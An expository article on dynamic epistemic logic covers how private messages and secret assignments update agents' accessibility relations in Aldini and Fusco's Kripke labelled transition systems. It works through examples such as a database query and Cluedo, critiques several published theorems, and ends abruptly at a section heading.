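# How private communication changes what agents can distinguish: dynamic epistemic semantics for multi-agent systems

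## Indistinguishable worlds and transition systems

Dynamic epistemic semantics is a branch of logic and theoretical computer science that models how the knowledge of several agents changes when they send each other messages or alter facts. An agent may be a person, a program or a processor in a network. The subject grew out of epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, whose standard interpretation goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Computer scientists took an interest because they were already reasoning about knowledge informally. For instance, a network protocol designer will argue that once the sender receives an acknowledgement, it knows the packet arrived and can safely discard its copy. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) pointed out that formal proofs about protocols traditionally left out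 such reasoning, and set out to make it exact.

Private messages are not as easy to model as messages that everyone hears. When one agent whispers to another, the listener learns something about the facts and the bystanders do not, and a single change to the model has to reflect both. The agents' updated information should also still behave like knowledge, which requires a relation between possible worlds to meet a structural condition.

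### Worlds an agent cannot tell apart

Epistemic logic describes what an agent knows in terms of the possibilities the agent cannot rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who cannot see into her yard, where there may be a hen, a dog, both or neither. "Hen" and "dog" are the atoms, which are basic statements that are either true or false. A possible world is one complete way the facts might be. Writing each world as the set of atoms true in it gives four worlds: {hen, dog}, {hen}, {dog} and the empty set ∅. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks, so Zoe can tell worlds with a hen from worlds without one, but she cannot tell {hen} from {hen, dog}, or {dog} from ∅.

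An accessibility relation records this. For an agent i, it is the set Rᵢ of pairs of worlds that i cannot tell apart, and each pair is a link. A set of worlds, a list of the atoms true in each, and one accessibility relation per agent together form a Kripke model, named after the logician Saul Kripke. Knowledge then has a one-line definition:

> Agent i knows that ψ in world w if and only if ψ holds in every world v such that (w, v) is in Rᵢ.

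Logicians write Kᵢψ for "agent i knows that ψ". Suppose the yard contains a hen and no dog. Zoe knows that there is a hen, because both {hen} and {hen, dog} contain one. She does not know whether there is a dog, because only the second contains one. To know *whether* p is to know that p or to know that not-p. Van Eijck's *Dynamic Epistemic Logics* describes this as being able to distinguish the states of affairs where p is true from those where it is false.

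Zoe's relation is reflexive, meaning that every world has a link to itself, since no information could help her tell a world from itself. So if she knows ψ, ψ is true, because knowing ψ requires it to hold in every world linked from the actual one, including the actual world itself. Her relation is also symmetric, meaning that if w has a link to v, then v has a link to w. For example, if what she hears in a yard with only a hen leaves open that both animals are there, then what she hears in a yard with both leaves open that only the hen is there. Symmetry corresponds to the less familiar principle that if ψ is true, the agent knows that she cannot exclude ψ.

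Transitivity means that if w has a link to v, and v has a link to u, then w has a link to u. This gives positive introspection, the principle that if an agent knows something, she knows that she knows it. Suppose Zoe knew that there was a hen but did not know that she knew it. Then there would be a world v that she could not tell from the actual one and in which she did not know that there was a hen. That world would have a link to a world u with no hen. By transitivity, the actual world would also have a link to u, so Zoe would not know that there was a hen, which contradicts the assumption.

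A relation with all three properties is an equivalence relation, and it divides the worlds into cells. A world's cell contains every world it is linked to. Reflexivity puts each world in its own cell. By symmetry and transitivity, any two worlds in a cell are linked to each other, and two cells that share a world are the same. Zoe has two cells, one of worlds with a hen and one of worlds without. She knows whatever is true in every world in the cell that contains the actual world.

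Agents also know what they do not know, a principle called negative introspection. If ψ fails at some world in a cell, the agent has a link to that world from every world in the cell. She does not know ψ at any of them, so she knows that she does not know it. S5 is the logic that contains these principles, and its theorems are exactly the formulas that hold in all models whose accessibility relations are equivalence relations. If an update destroys reflexivity, symmetry or transitivity, the corresponding principle is no longer guaranteed.

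Human knowledge may not obey S5. Hintikka rejected negative introspection. The lecture notes *Logic 2* argue against symmetry, assuming that we know ordinary things about the external world, such as that we have hands. An ordinary life with hands is compatible with everything a deceived brain in a vat knows, so the vat world is linked to the ordinary one. The reverse link fails because someone who knows that she has hands can rule out the vat. These models also face the problem of logical omniscience. Any consequence of what an agent knows, however remote, must hold in every linked world, so the agent knows it too.

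These objections are serious for a theory of human knowledge but matter less here. If "cannot tell apart" means that two worlds give the agent exactly the same information, then the relation is symmetric and transitive, because sameness is. Someone checking a protocol also usually wants to know what follows from the data a machine holds, whether or not the machine has derived it.

Belief requires weaker conditions than knowledge, because people can believe falsehoods. The usual choice is KD45, which keeps both introspection principles but, instead of reflexivity, requires only that every world have a link to some world, not necessarily itself. Beliefs are then consistent but can be wrong, and a link from one world to another no longer implies a link back. If an agent is certain that no message was sent when one was, all the agent's links from the actual world lead to other worlds. An update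 can turn knowledge into this kind of belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* notes that reflexivity may fail after a private announcement if the other agents do not consider it possible that anyone has learned anything.

### Knowledge about what others know

With several agents, ψ in Kᵢψ may itself be a statement about somebody's knowledge. van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, give the case of a person who e-mails the date of a dinner to a friend. Call them host and guest, and let m be the statement that the dinner is on that date. Once the guest has read the e-mail, the guest knows m, and knows that the host knows m. The host cannot assume that the guest has read it, and so does not know that the guest knows m. Three worlds are enough to model this:

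```
w1: {m}  ——— host ———  w2: {m}  ——— guest ———  w3: ∅
(actual)
```

The guest has read the message in w1 but not in w2. The same atoms are true in both worlds, but they differ in the guest's link from w2 to w3, which represents the guest's ignorance. Merging w1 and w2 would destroy the example. In general, models of nested knowledge need several copies of a world with the same facts.

A group can also know something that none of its members knows. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016), two people set out to visit a mutual friend. One knows that the friend is at home or at work, and the other knows that the friend is at work or at the café. They have distributed knowledge that the friend is at work, because they would know it if they pooled what they know. In the model, the group's relation contains only the links that all members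 share, because the group can tell two worlds apart if any member can.

Common knowledge is much stronger. It requires that everyone in the group knows ψ, that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In the model, ψ must hold in every world reachable from the actual world by a chain of links, which may belong to different members of the group. Host and guest both know m, but a chain leads from w1 through w2 to w3, where m is false, so m is not common knowledge between them.

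The standard illustration is the muddy children puzzle, which Halpern and Moses analyse at length. In one version, two children have mud on their foreheads. Each sees the other's forehead but not her own, so both know that at least one child is muddy. Their father says this aloud, then asks repeatedly whether anyone can prove that she is muddy. Both say no the first time and yes the second, because each reasons that if her own forehead were clean, the other would have seen no mud and answered yes the first time. This reasoning depends on the father's statement, since without it neither child could be sure the other knew that anyone was muddy. Both already knew what he told them, but his saying it aloud made it common knowledge. Telling each child privately, without the other noticing, would not have helped.

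### States, actions and the silent step

A Kripke model describes a single moment. To describe change, computer scientists who study concurrency (systems whose parts run side by side and interact) use a different graph, the labelled transition system. It consists of states and arrows between them, and each arrow is labelled with the action that leads from one state to the next. Often one state is marked as the initial one. Two arrows from the same state may have the same label, which means the action can have more than one outcome. For example, a state in which a coin is about to be tossed has two arrows labelled "toss", one to a state where "heads" is true and one to a state where it is false.

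Hennessy-Milner logic is the basic language for such systems. The formula ⟨a⟩φ is true in a state if at least one arrow named a leads from it to a state where φ is true, so φ *can* hold after action a. The formula [a]φ requires φ to hold after every arrow named a. Before the toss, ⟨toss⟩heads is true and [toss]heads is false. In a state with no "toss" arrow, ⟨toss⟩heads is false because it has no example, and [toss]heads is true because it has no counterexample. *Trace Equivalence and Epistemic Logic to Express Security Properties* (2019) restates the result that, if each action leads to only finitely many states, systems that satisfy the same formulas are observationally equivalent, meaning that an outside observer cannot tell them apart.

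The action name τ stands for a silent step, one that happens inside the system and whose nature can't be observed from outside. *A process algebraic framework for multi-agent dynamic epistemic systems* (Aldini, 2024) uses τ for private communication. The sender's output and the receiver's matching input happen as a single step, and the arrow for that step is labeled τ, which doesn't show who spoke to whom or about what. When an agent changes a fact without telling anyone, that step is also labeled τ.

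Labelled transition systems and sets of worlds with accessibility relations are nearly the same mathematical objects. Both consist of points and labelled pairs of points, and Aldini and Fusco (2026) prove a one-to-one correspondence between them in *Bridging concurrency theory and epistemic models*. They differ in what the labels mean. An arrow labelled "toss" leads to a state the system may enter next, while a link labelled "Bob" leads to a world that, for all Bob can tell, is the current one.

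Modelling agents whose knowledge changes requires reading arrows both as indistinguishability and as transitions. A Kripke model can represent Bob's ignorance, but it doesn't determine what he will know after he receives a message. A transition system represents the message as an arrow but doesn't represent Bob's ignorance, and if the arrow is labelled τ, it doesn't show the message's content either. There is more than one way to combine the two. Each state can carry its own accessibility relations, the message can have its own model (an event model), or the links between indistinguishable states can come from a record of what each agent has observed.

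### Ann, Bob and Cath

A small example is enough to compare these methods. It has one atom, p, which is true. Ann knows whether p, but Bob and Cath do not. Ann then tells Bob that p.

Before the message there are two worlds, {p} and ∅, and {p} is the actual one. Leaving out the links from each world to itself, the model looks like this:

```
{p}  ——— Bob, Cath ———  ∅
(actual)
```

Written out in full, the three relations are these:

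| Agent | Links before the message | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | ({p}, {p}), (∅, ∅) | two cells of one world each |
| Bob | ({p}, {p}), (∅, ∅), ({p}, ∅), (∅, {p}) | one cell of two worlds |
| Cath | ({p}, {p}), (∅, ∅), ({p}, ∅), (∅, {p}) | one cell of two worlds |

All three are equivalence relations. Ann knows p because {p} is alone in its cell of her partition. Bob and Cath do not know p, and would not even if they pooled their information, because neither can distinguish {p} from ∅. They know that Ann knows whether p, since she does in both worlds, and this is common knowledge among the three.

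As a transition system, the story has two states, one before the message and one after, and an arrow named τ from the first to the second. In the first state, "⟨τ⟩ Bob knows p" should be true and "⟨τ⟩ Cath knows p" should be false. This requires a rule, called an update, that takes the relations before the message and returns the relations after it.

The simplest update is a public announcement, a true statement that all agents hear and that everyone knows everyone hears. Jan Plaza gave it a logic in 1989. The update deletes every world in which the statement is false, along with its links. The remaining worlds keep their atoms and the links between them. Lerouvillois and Straßburger (2026) observe in *Going Deep Inside Public Announcement Logic* that each further announcement can only shrink the model. In van Eijck's example, a bartender asks three logicians whether everyone wants beer.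 Each knows only her own wish, so there are eight worlds. The first says "I don't know." She would have said no if she did not want beer, so the four worlds in which she does not want it are deleted. The second gives the same answer, which deletes two more, and the third can then answer yes or no.

If Ann says p aloud to both her friends, the world ∅ disappears. Only {p} remains, each agent has a single link from it to itself, and p is common knowledge. An announced atom always becomes common knowledge, but some other announced statements do not. Suppose Ann says, "p is true and Bob doesn't know it." Her sentence is true when she says it, but the announcement also removes ∅, so Bob then knows p and the sentence is false.

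Deleting worlds preserves an equivalence relation, because reflexivity, symmetry and transitivity require only certain links between the remaining worlds, and deletion removes none of these. It may not preserve a KD45 relation, which must link every world to at least one world, because it can remove all the worlds that a remaining world links to. For example, if an agent is wrongly certain that p is false, his only link from {p} leads to ∅. A public announcement of p deletes ∅ and leaves him with no links. He then believes every statement, including contradictions, because belief requires only that a statement hold in all the worlds he considers possible, and there are none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore restricts announcements in such models to statements consistent with what every agent believes.

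If Ann instead whispers p to Bob, deleting ∅ would correctly represent Bob's knowledge but not Cath's. With {p} as the only world left, Cath would know p without having heard the whisper. All agents share the same set of worlds, so a world can't be removed for Bob alone. The model therefore has to keep ∅ and Cath's link between it and {p}, and represent the change in Bob's knowledge by changing his links or adding copies of worlds.

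## Giving every state its own model of what agents know

We can model Ann's whisper by keeping both worlds and changing only Bob's links. His links then depend on what has happened so far, so it is natural to store them in the states of a transition system. Each state has one accessibility relation per agent, and an action leads from a state with the old relations to a state with the new ones. Aldini built a framework on this idea. Aldini and Fusco later added a proof system, messages with several receivers, and actions that an agent can take only if it knows something specific. They call the structure a Kripke labelled transition system, or KLTS.

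### States and worlds

A KLTS has four parts:

- a labelled transition system with an initial state,
- a non-empty set At of atoms,
- a non-empty set of agents, and
- a function r that gives, for each agent i and each state s, an accessibility relation r(i, s) between subsets of At.

A model over a KLTS adds a valuation v, where v(s) is the set of atoms true in state s. The logic uses only models in which every r(i, s) is an equivalence relation.

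"State" and "world" now mean different things. A state is a point the system can reach, and a world is a set of true atoms, one way the facts might be. Every state s has the same worlds, all 2ⁿ subsets of the n atoms in At, and v(s) is the actual world at s. Unlike worlds, two states can have the same true atoms and still differ, because the agents know different things in them or because different actions are possible.

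In the example of Ann, Bob and Cath, the state before the whisper has the actual world {p} and the three relations listed earlier. The state after it has the same actual world and the same relations for Ann and Cath, but Bob's relation no longer links {p} and ∅. An arrow labelled τ leads from the first state to the second. The definition of a KLTS doesn't require any connection between the relations in the two states, so the rules that generate the arrows must describe how a message changes them.

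### Knowledge inside, actions outside

The logic for these models is Epistemic Hennessy-Milner Logic (EHML), and its formulas come in two layers. Both layers use atoms, "not" and "and". Inner formulas can also use the knowledge operators Kᵢ, while outer formulas can also use the action operators ⟨π⟩ and any inner formula ψ enclosed in corner brackets, ⌜ψ⌝.

An outer formula is true or false in a state, and ⟨π⟩φ means the same as in Hennessy-Milner logic. The formula ⌜ψ⌝ is true in a state s if ψ is true at the world v(s) in s's Kripke model, where agent i's relation is r(i, s).

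The formula that the whisper should make true is now written ⟨τ⟩⌜K_Bob p⌝, and the one it should make false is ⟨τ⟩⌜K_Cath p⌝. The language can also express knowledge about knowledge, as in ⟨τ⟩⌜K_Ann K_Bob p⌝. But an action operator can't appear inside a knowledge operator, so the language can't express that Ann knows that Bob *will* know p if she tells him.

Aldini and Fusco exclude such formulas on purpose. They have nondeterministic systems in mind and find it unintuitive that agents should know how such a system will evolve. The semantics fits this choice because a world is only a set of atoms, with no arrows leaving it. "After τ, Bob knows p" is therefore neither true nor false at a world that Ann considers possible.

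In the closest earlier framework, Kᵢ can apply to a formula about the next step, which EHML excludes. *An Epistemic Logic for Labelled Transition Systems* (Knight, Mardare and Panangaden, 2011) defines the agents' relations first between the states themselves, and then between histories of states and actions. The agents see and remember every action, and transitions may be nondeterministic. An agent can be ignorant of which outcome will occur and still know what all the outcomes have in common, just as someone about to toss a coin knows that it will land on one side or the other. Nondeterminism therefore doesn't by itself justify the restriction in EHML. The main benefit of the restriction is simplicity, since the two layers can be analysed separately with existing methods for each. However, EHML can't express an agent's plans, because the agent would have to know what its actions will bring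 about.

### The rule for guarded actions

Designers specify a KLTS by writing a short program for each agent in a process algebra, a language in which a program can perform an action and continue, choose between alternatives, or call a named program. The programs, the initial relations and the set of initially true atoms form a pool of agents. Each configuration of the pool is a state, and three rules determine the arrows.

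A guarded action has the form [ψ]b. Agent j can perform b if j *knows* ψ in the current state. If p is true but j doesn't know that it is, j can't perform [p]b. When j performs b, the arrow has the label j.b and j's program advances, while all relations and true atoms stay the same.

An agent can also act on its own ignorance. The guard in [¬K_j p]b requires j to know that it does not know p, which, by negative introspection, is true whenever j does not know p. The rule for guarded actions leaves every agent's links in place, so the other agents learn nothing from them, even though someone who saw j perform [p]b could infer that j knows p.

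### The rule for communication

A message needs a sender j, a set J of receivers that does not include j, and a formula ψ. The rule works as follows:

1. The sender's program must be ready to output ψ under some action name a, and every receiver's program must be ready for an input under the same name.
2. The sender must know ψ in the current state s.
3. The sender and all the receivers advance together, in a single step labelled τ.
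4. Each receiver loses every link between a world where ψ is true and a world where ψ is false. The truth of ψ is that of the old state s.
5. The sender's relation, the relations of all outsiders and the true atoms stay the same.

When Ann tells Bob that p, the second condition holds because Ann's only link from {p} leads back to {p}. Two of Bob's four links, ({p}, ∅) and (∅, {p}), connect worlds that differ on p, so the update removes them and Bob now knows p. Cath keeps all four of her links, so she still does not know p, as required.

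An agent can send only what it knows, and because the relations are reflexive, whatever it knows is true. Agents therefore can't lie or pass on mistakes, and Aldini leaves false beliefs and dishonest agents for later work. A true message can still become false when it is sent. After Ann tells Bob "p is true and Bob doesn't know it", Bob does know p. According to Aldini, this can happen only when the message involves a statement that the receiver does not know something.

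The whisper removes the links throughout Bob's relation, not only around the actual world. Under the new relation, he would know that p was false if it were false. He has therefore learned *whether* p in every world, including those Cath considers possible, and this affects what she knows about him.

The receiver learns the content of a message but not what follows from the fact that it was sent. Suppose the example has a second atom q, and Ann knows whether p is true only if q is true. She can then distinguish {p, q} and {q} from every other world, but she can't distinguish {p} from ∅. Bob can't distinguish any of the four worlds, and the actual one is {p, q}. When Ann sends him p, the rule removes his links between worlds where p is true and worlds where it is false, but he still can't distinguish {p, q} from {p}. Ann does not know p in {p}, so Bob knows p but does not know that Ann knows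 it, even though she has just sent it to him and the rule lets agents send only what they know. To give him this knowledge, she has to send the formula K_Ann p instead of p.

In Aldini's work, each message has only one receiver. When a message has several, they all lose their links between worlds where ψ is true and worlds where it is false in the same step. If ψ is an atom, it becomes common knowledge among them, because no chain of their links leads from the actual world to one where ψ is false.

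### The rule for assignments

The action set(p, w) makes the atom p true if w is 1 and false if w is 0. Any agent can perform it at any time, and the arrow again has the label τ, since nobody else notices. The rule changes the relations in two ways:

- The agent that sets p loses all its links between worlds that differ on p. It now knows the value of p.
- Every other agent gains links in both directions between Y and Y ∪ {p}, for every world Y that does not contain p. These are the pairs of worlds that differ in p and nothing else. A closure step, meant to keep the relation transitive, then adds a link from X to Y wherever there is a link from X to some Z and another from Z to Y.

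The added links are needed to keep a secret change from giving the other agents information. Suppose Ann has told Bob that p and later makes p false in secret, so the actual world moves from {p} to ∅. If Bob's relation stayed the same, it would still separate the two worlds, and his only link from ∅ would lead to ∅. He would know that p is false without anyone having told him, because an agent whose relation separates worlds by the value of an atom knows that value, even after it changes. With the added links, Bob doesn't know whether p. He can't be modeled as still believing that p is true, because that belief would be false and a reflexive relation can't represent a false belief.

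Aldini and Fusco give a theorem that if the initial relations are equivalence relations, then the relations in every state the pool can reach are also equivalence relations.

### A database query

Two of the examples come from FIPA, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, which published standards for communication between software agents. In its query protocol, one agent asks another whether some proposition is true. The other agent decides whether to accept the request and communicates its decision. If it accepts, it then either answers or fails to answer. In Aldini and Fusco's version, a web application asks and a database server answers.

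Take a database with a single proposition p, which is true. A second atom, acc, is true when the server has accepted the request, and is false at first. The four worlds are {acc, p}, {acc}, {p} and ∅. The server can tell them all apart throughout, and the application can't distinguish any of them at the start. If the server accepts and answers, the run looks like this:

| Step | Label | True atoms | The application's cells |
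|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | p | one cell of four worlds |
| The application sends its query | τ | p | one cell of four worlds |
| The server sets acc to 1 | τ | acc, p | one cell of four worlds |
| The server sends acc | τ | acc, p | {acc, p} with {acc}; {p} with ∅ |
| The application registers the acceptance | is_agree | acc, p | unchanged |
| The server sends p | τ | acc, p | four cells of one world each |
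| The application finishes | ok | acc, p | unchanged |

The query removes no links because its content is ⊤, the formula that is true in every world. The assignment adds no links because the application already has all sixteen. The message acc then removes eight, and the message p removes four more, leaving only the link from each world to itself.

The guard on is_agree is acc, so the application can take this step only once the message has reached it, even though acc is already true one step earlier. At the end, the server's program offers a choice between sending p, sending not-p and reporting a failure. The server can't send not-p because it doesn't know not-p, so the designer needs no extra condition to prevent this.

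The formula ⟨τ⟩⟨τ⟩⟨τ⟩⟨is_agree⟩⟨τ⟩⌜K_App p⌝ is true in the initial state because the table describes a path that satisfies it. The formula requires only one such path, and others may end differently. The server may refuse, in which case the application can't perform is_agree, or it may accept and then fail. Another formula, true in every state, means that if the application can perform ok, it knows the truth value of at least one proposition in the database.

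After a refusal, a failure or a successful answer, both programs return to where they started. The KLTS has separate states for these cases because the application knows different things in each, whereas a transition system without relations would have a single state for all of them. After a refusal the application knows that acc is false, after a failure it knows that acc is true, and after an answer it also knows p. If the server set acc back to 0 at the end of each round, the application would lose its knowledge of acc, and the states after a refusal and a failure would both match the initial state.

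In the other FIPA example, a client calls for proposals from two providers, and each replies with the condition under which it offers its service (p₁ or p₂). The client requires that r₁ is false and r₂ is true. It knows that r₁ and p₁ together would make the first offer acceptable (acc₁), and that r₂ and p₂ together would make the second acceptable (acc₂). When the first provider sends p₁, the client cannot infer acc₁, because r₁ is false. It knows that it does not know acc₁, and a guard that checks for this lets it reject the offer. When the second provider sends p₂, the client should be able to infer acc₂ and accept.

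It can't do so in the model as Aldini and Fusco define it. Their initial valuation makes r₂, p₁ and p₂ true and acc₂ false. "r₂ and p₂ imply acc₂" is false in that world, so no agent with a reflexive relation can know it, and the client never comes to know acc₂. Making acc₂ true from the start repairs the example. The slip is easy to make because in everyday reasoning "this would be acceptable" sounds like a conclusion that the client has yet to draw, while in the model it is a fact that the client discovers.

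### Proofs, decisions and equivalent states

Aldini and Fusco prove three main theorems about EHML.

The system is complete, meaning that a formula is provable in it if and only if it is true in every state of every model. It combines axioms for Hennessy-Milner logic in the outer layer with the axioms of S5 in the inner one. Further rules move corner brackets through "not" and "and", so that ⌜¬ψ⌝ and ¬⌜ψ⌝ are interchangeable. A formula can be valid because of the outer layer or the inner one. For example, "If every π-step leads to a state where p is true and ⌜K_Bob q⌝ is true, then every π-step leads to a state where p is true" is valid whatever the brackets contain. "If Bob knows p, he does not know not-p", in brackets, is valid because of S5. The completeness proof replaces each bracketed formula with an atom that does not occur elsewhere, and then relies on the known completeness of the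 two component logics.

EHML is also decidable, so an algorithm can determine whether any given formula is provable. The algorithm replaces the bracketed formulas with fresh atoms and tests the result in the outer logic. If the test fails, it looks for bracketed formulas that are theorems of S5, replaces these with ⊤, regroups the rest and tries again. Each round leaves fewer bracketed formulas, so the algorithm must stop.

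The bisimulation theorem says when two states are the same as far as the logic can tell. Two states s and t are bisimilar if some equivalence relation on states contains the pair and every pair (s, t) in it meets these conditions:

- The same atoms are true in s and t.
- For every arrow from s there is an arrow from t with the same label, and the two arrows lead to states that again form a pair in the relation.
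- Starting from the actual world, every link that an agent has in s has a counterpart for that agent in t, and the worlds it leads to match in the same way.

In an image-finite model, two states are bisimilar if and only if they satisfy the same EHML formulas. A model is image-finite if each action leads from any state to only finitely many states and each agent has only finitely many links from any world. The proof needs this to build a formula that separates two states. Suppose s has a π-arrow to s′, and t has no π-arrow to a state that satisfies the same formulas as s′. Then for each state t can reach by π, there is a formula that is true in s′ and false in that state. Joining these formulas with "and" and putting ⟨π⟩ in front gives a formula that is true in s and false in t. If t could reach infinitely many states by π, the joined formula might be infinitely long, and the language has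 no such formulas.

Knight and colleagues attribute the original theorem, for transition systems without knowledge, to van Benthem and, independently, to Hennessy and Milner. *Library-Grade Modal Logic* (2026) contains a formalised proof of a version with atoms, in which bisimilar states must have the same true atoms.

In EHML, the third condition requires each agent to have exactly the same links in both states, at least among the worlds reachable from the actual one through a chain of links. This is because matching worlds must contain the same atoms, and a world is just its set of atoms, so a world can match only itself. The published definition calls the matching an equivalence relation between worlds. If this relation had to cover unreachable worlds too, the theorem would be false, because links that no formula can detect could then prevent two states from being bisimilar.

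### One world per valuation

Because each set of atoms occurs only once in a state, some statements are valid in these models that are not theorems of S5. Suppose that p is the only atom, and consider this formula:

> (p ∧ K_Bob p) → K_Ann(p → K_Bob p)

In words, if p is true and Bob knows it, then Ann knows that if p is true, Bob knows it. With one atom there are two worlds, {p} and ∅. If the left-hand side is true, the actual world is {p} and Bob knows p there, so "if p, then Bob knows p" is true at {p}. It is also true at ∅, because p is false there. Since it is true in both worlds, Ann knows it whatever her links are.

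S5 doesn't prove this formula, and the e-mail about the dinner is a counterexample. Let p be the statement about the date, Ann the host and Bob the guest. Ann can't tell w1, where Bob has read the e-mail, from w2, where he has not, so she does not know that if p is true, Bob knows it. The same atoms are true in both worlds, so a KLTS with p as its only atom has to merge them and cannot represent a sender who wonders whether her message has arrived.

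Adding a second atom, "the guest has read the e-mail", distinguishes the two worlds, so the formula is no longer valid. But the same problem arises for any finite number of atoms. Let χ be the conjunction of every atom in At that is true in the world {p} and the negation of every atom that is false there. Then (χ ∧ K_Bob p) → K_Ann(χ → K_Bob p) is valid for the same reason as before, but still not provable in S5.

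The completeness theorem is therefore false if At is finite, and Aldini and Fusco require only that At be non-empty. Their proof treats "valid in all S5 models" and "valid in all EHML models" as equivalent for inner formulas, but with finitely many atoms the second does not imply the first. The implication does hold if At is infinite. A formula that is true somewhere in an S5 model is also true somewhere in a finite one. The formula contains only finitely many atoms, so infinitely many remain unused. Giving each world of the finite model its own combination of unused atoms ensures that no two worlds are the same set, without changing the truth of the formula. *Variable Forgetting in Reasoning about Knowledge* (2014) proves a result of this kind by adding atoms for each agent to observe, so that two worlds agree on an agent's observed atoms exactly when they lie in the same cell for that agent.

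Infinitely many atoms cause trouble for another lemma in the framework, that the model of any pool of agents is image-finite. The web application starts with all worlds in a single cell, so if At were infinite, each world would have infinitely many links. The lemma holds if At is finite, or if the designer makes sure that every agent's cells are finite at the start. One can reconcile the two results by keeping an infinite stock of atoms for the logic and using finitely many for each system. The proof system is then still sound for that system, but some formulas that are true of it can't be proved from the axioms.

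Gattinger (2019), in *Towards Symbolic Factual Change in DEL*, encountered the same property in compact encodings that let a computer check large models. In an ordinary Kripke model, he writes, worlds get "their meaning but not their identity" from the atoms true in them, whereas in his encodings a world is identical with its set of atoms. Suppose a coin lies heads up, and someone tosses it and shows the result to only one of two agents. In an ordinary model, the name of each new world can record which old world it came from. A set of atoms has no such name, so whenever a fact changes, he stores the atom's old value in a fresh copy of it. This adds new atoms over time, but none of the three KLTS rules adds to the fixed set At. A designer who wants one agent to be unsure about another's knowledge therefore has to include, from the start, atoms that distinguish the cases.

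### Can anyone win at Cluedo?

The largest example, which appears in both Aldini's paper and Aldini and Fusco's, is a simplified version of the board game Cluedo. It has eight cards, a dealer and three players. The dealer secretly puts two cards aside and deals two to each player, in one of 28 × 15 × 6 = 2,520 ways. On her turn, a player names two cards and asks each of the others about them. Anyone who holds one or both must secretly show her one, and the third player learns only that there was a card to show. A player wins when she knows which two cards the dealer put aside.

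For each player and card, the model has an atom meaning that the player holds the card. For each card i, it also has an atom qᵢ meaning that i is one of the two secret cards. That makes 24 + 8 = 32 atoms, so every state has about 4.3 billion worlds. The dealer can tell all of them apart. At the start, each player can tell two worlds apart if and only if she holds different cards in them. Assignments by the dealer represent the deal, and messages represent everything else.

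A version of the same game for NuSMV, a widely used checker for finite-state systems, takes about 200 lines and 58 variables and has about 2²⁰ states. It covers only one of the 2,520 possible deals, and its players infer nothing from exchanges between the other two. A designer would have to spell out each such inference. The update rules in the process algebra produce these inferences automatically, so the process algebra description is much shorter. The comparison concerns only how easy the game is to describe, not how long it would take to check.

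Aldini and Fusco say that their model has a path to a state in which some player knows the two secret cards, and another path on which nobody ever knows them. Only the second claim is correct, because no player in the model can ever know the secret cards.

To see why, consider any player, any card k, and two worlds that differ only in the atom q_k. At the start the player has a link between these worlds, because her own hand is the same in both. A message can remove this link only if its content is true in one world and false in the other. Every message a player receives is either ⊤ or a statement about which cards some player holds, so it has the same truth value in both worlds. An assignment removes links only for the agent that makes it, and only the dealer makes assignments. The link therefore remains in every state the game can reach, so the player always considers it possible that card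 k is not one of the secret cards.

A human player would infer that a card nobody holds must be one of the dealer's. This inference depends on the rules of the deal: every card is in exactly one place, each player has two, and two are secret. The players in the model do not know these rules. Their relations include worlds where one card is in three hands at once or all eight cards are secret.

We can't build the rules into the starting relations. All atoms are false before the deal, so the rules are false too, and nobody can know them. Even if the players could at first tell worlds that obey the rules from worlds that break them, the deal would undo this. When the dealer makes q_k true, every player gains links between worlds that differ only in q_k, and at most one of two such worlds obeys the rules.

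The dealer can instead send the rules to all the players after dealing. By then the dealer knows the rules, because they are true and the dealer can tell every world apart. Before this message, a player's cell contains 2²⁴ worlds, nearly 17 million, because she knows the values of her own eight atoms but not those of the other 24. After it, her cell contains only the 15 × 6 = 90 deals that follow the rules and fit her hand.

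The players' programs need another repair. Each program starts by waiting for cards from the dealer and returns to that step after every exchange. The dealer deals only once, so the game gets stuck during the first turn. A separate program for play after the deal fixes this.

With both changes, a player can win on her first turn. Suppose she holds cards 1 and 2, the secret cards are 7 and 8, and she happens to ask about 7 and 8. Both other players reply that they have neither. Six of the 90 deals remain, and they differ only in how the other two players share cards 3 to 6. The secret cards are 7 and 8 in all six, so she knows which cards are secret.

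## Why removing and adding links can preserve equivalence

Every state that a pool of agents can reach is finitely many arrows away from the initial one. To prove Aldini and Fusco's theorem that all relations remain equivalence relations, it is therefore enough to show that each arrow preserves equivalence.

Guarded actions don't change any links. A message removes links for each receiver, while an assignment removes links for the agent that makes it and adds links for everyone else. Removing links this way preserves equivalence. Adding links also preserves it if the rule adds enough, but the rule Aldini published in 2024, which Aldini and Fusco kept in 2026, sometimes adds too few. The theorem is false for that rule, though a small change repairs it.

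### Removing links

Suppose an agent with relation R receives the message ψ. Let E_ψ be the set of all pairs of worlds in which ψ has the same truth value. The agent keeps only the links in E_ψ, so its new relation is R ∩ E_ψ.

E_ψ is an equivalence relation because it relates two worlds exactly when ψ has the same truth value in both. Galimullin and Velázquez-Quesada use the same relation in *Topic-Based Communication Between Agents* and note that it has at most two cells, one where ψ is true and one where it is false. *The geometry of diagonal groups* (2020) describes the general construction, in which any function on a set divides the set into cells, with two elements in the same cell if the function gives them the same value. For E_ψ, the function gives each world the truth value of ψ at that world.

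The intersection of two equivalence relations R and E on the same worlds is always an equivalence relation:

- **Reflexive:** the link from X to itself is in R and in E, so it is in the intersection.
- **Symmetric:** if the link from X to Y is in both relations, then the link from Y to X is in both.
- **Transitive:** if the links from X to Y and from Y to Z are in both relations, then R contains the link from X to Z because R is transitive, and E contains it because E is transitive.

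Each new cell is the overlap of a cell of R with a cell of E_ψ, so a message splits each of the receiver's cells into at most two. When Ann tells Bob that p, his single cell, which contains the worlds {p} and ∅, splits into two cells of one world each.

The agent that sets an atom p loses its links between worlds that differ on p. Its new relation is R ∩ E_p, so this is the same update with ψ = p and needs no separate proof.

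The argument relies on the rule evaluating ψ only once, in the old state. Suppose Ann sends Bob the message "p is true and Bob doesn't know it". In the old state this is true in {p} and false in ∅, so Bob loses the links in both directions. Suppose instead that a program removed links one at a time and evaluated the message again after each removal. Once the link from {p} to ∅ was gone, Bob would know p in {p}, so the message would be false there, as it is in ∅. Since the message would then have the same truth value in both worlds, the program would keep the link from ∅ to {p}, and Bob's relation would no longer be symmetric.

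### Two rules that break equivalence

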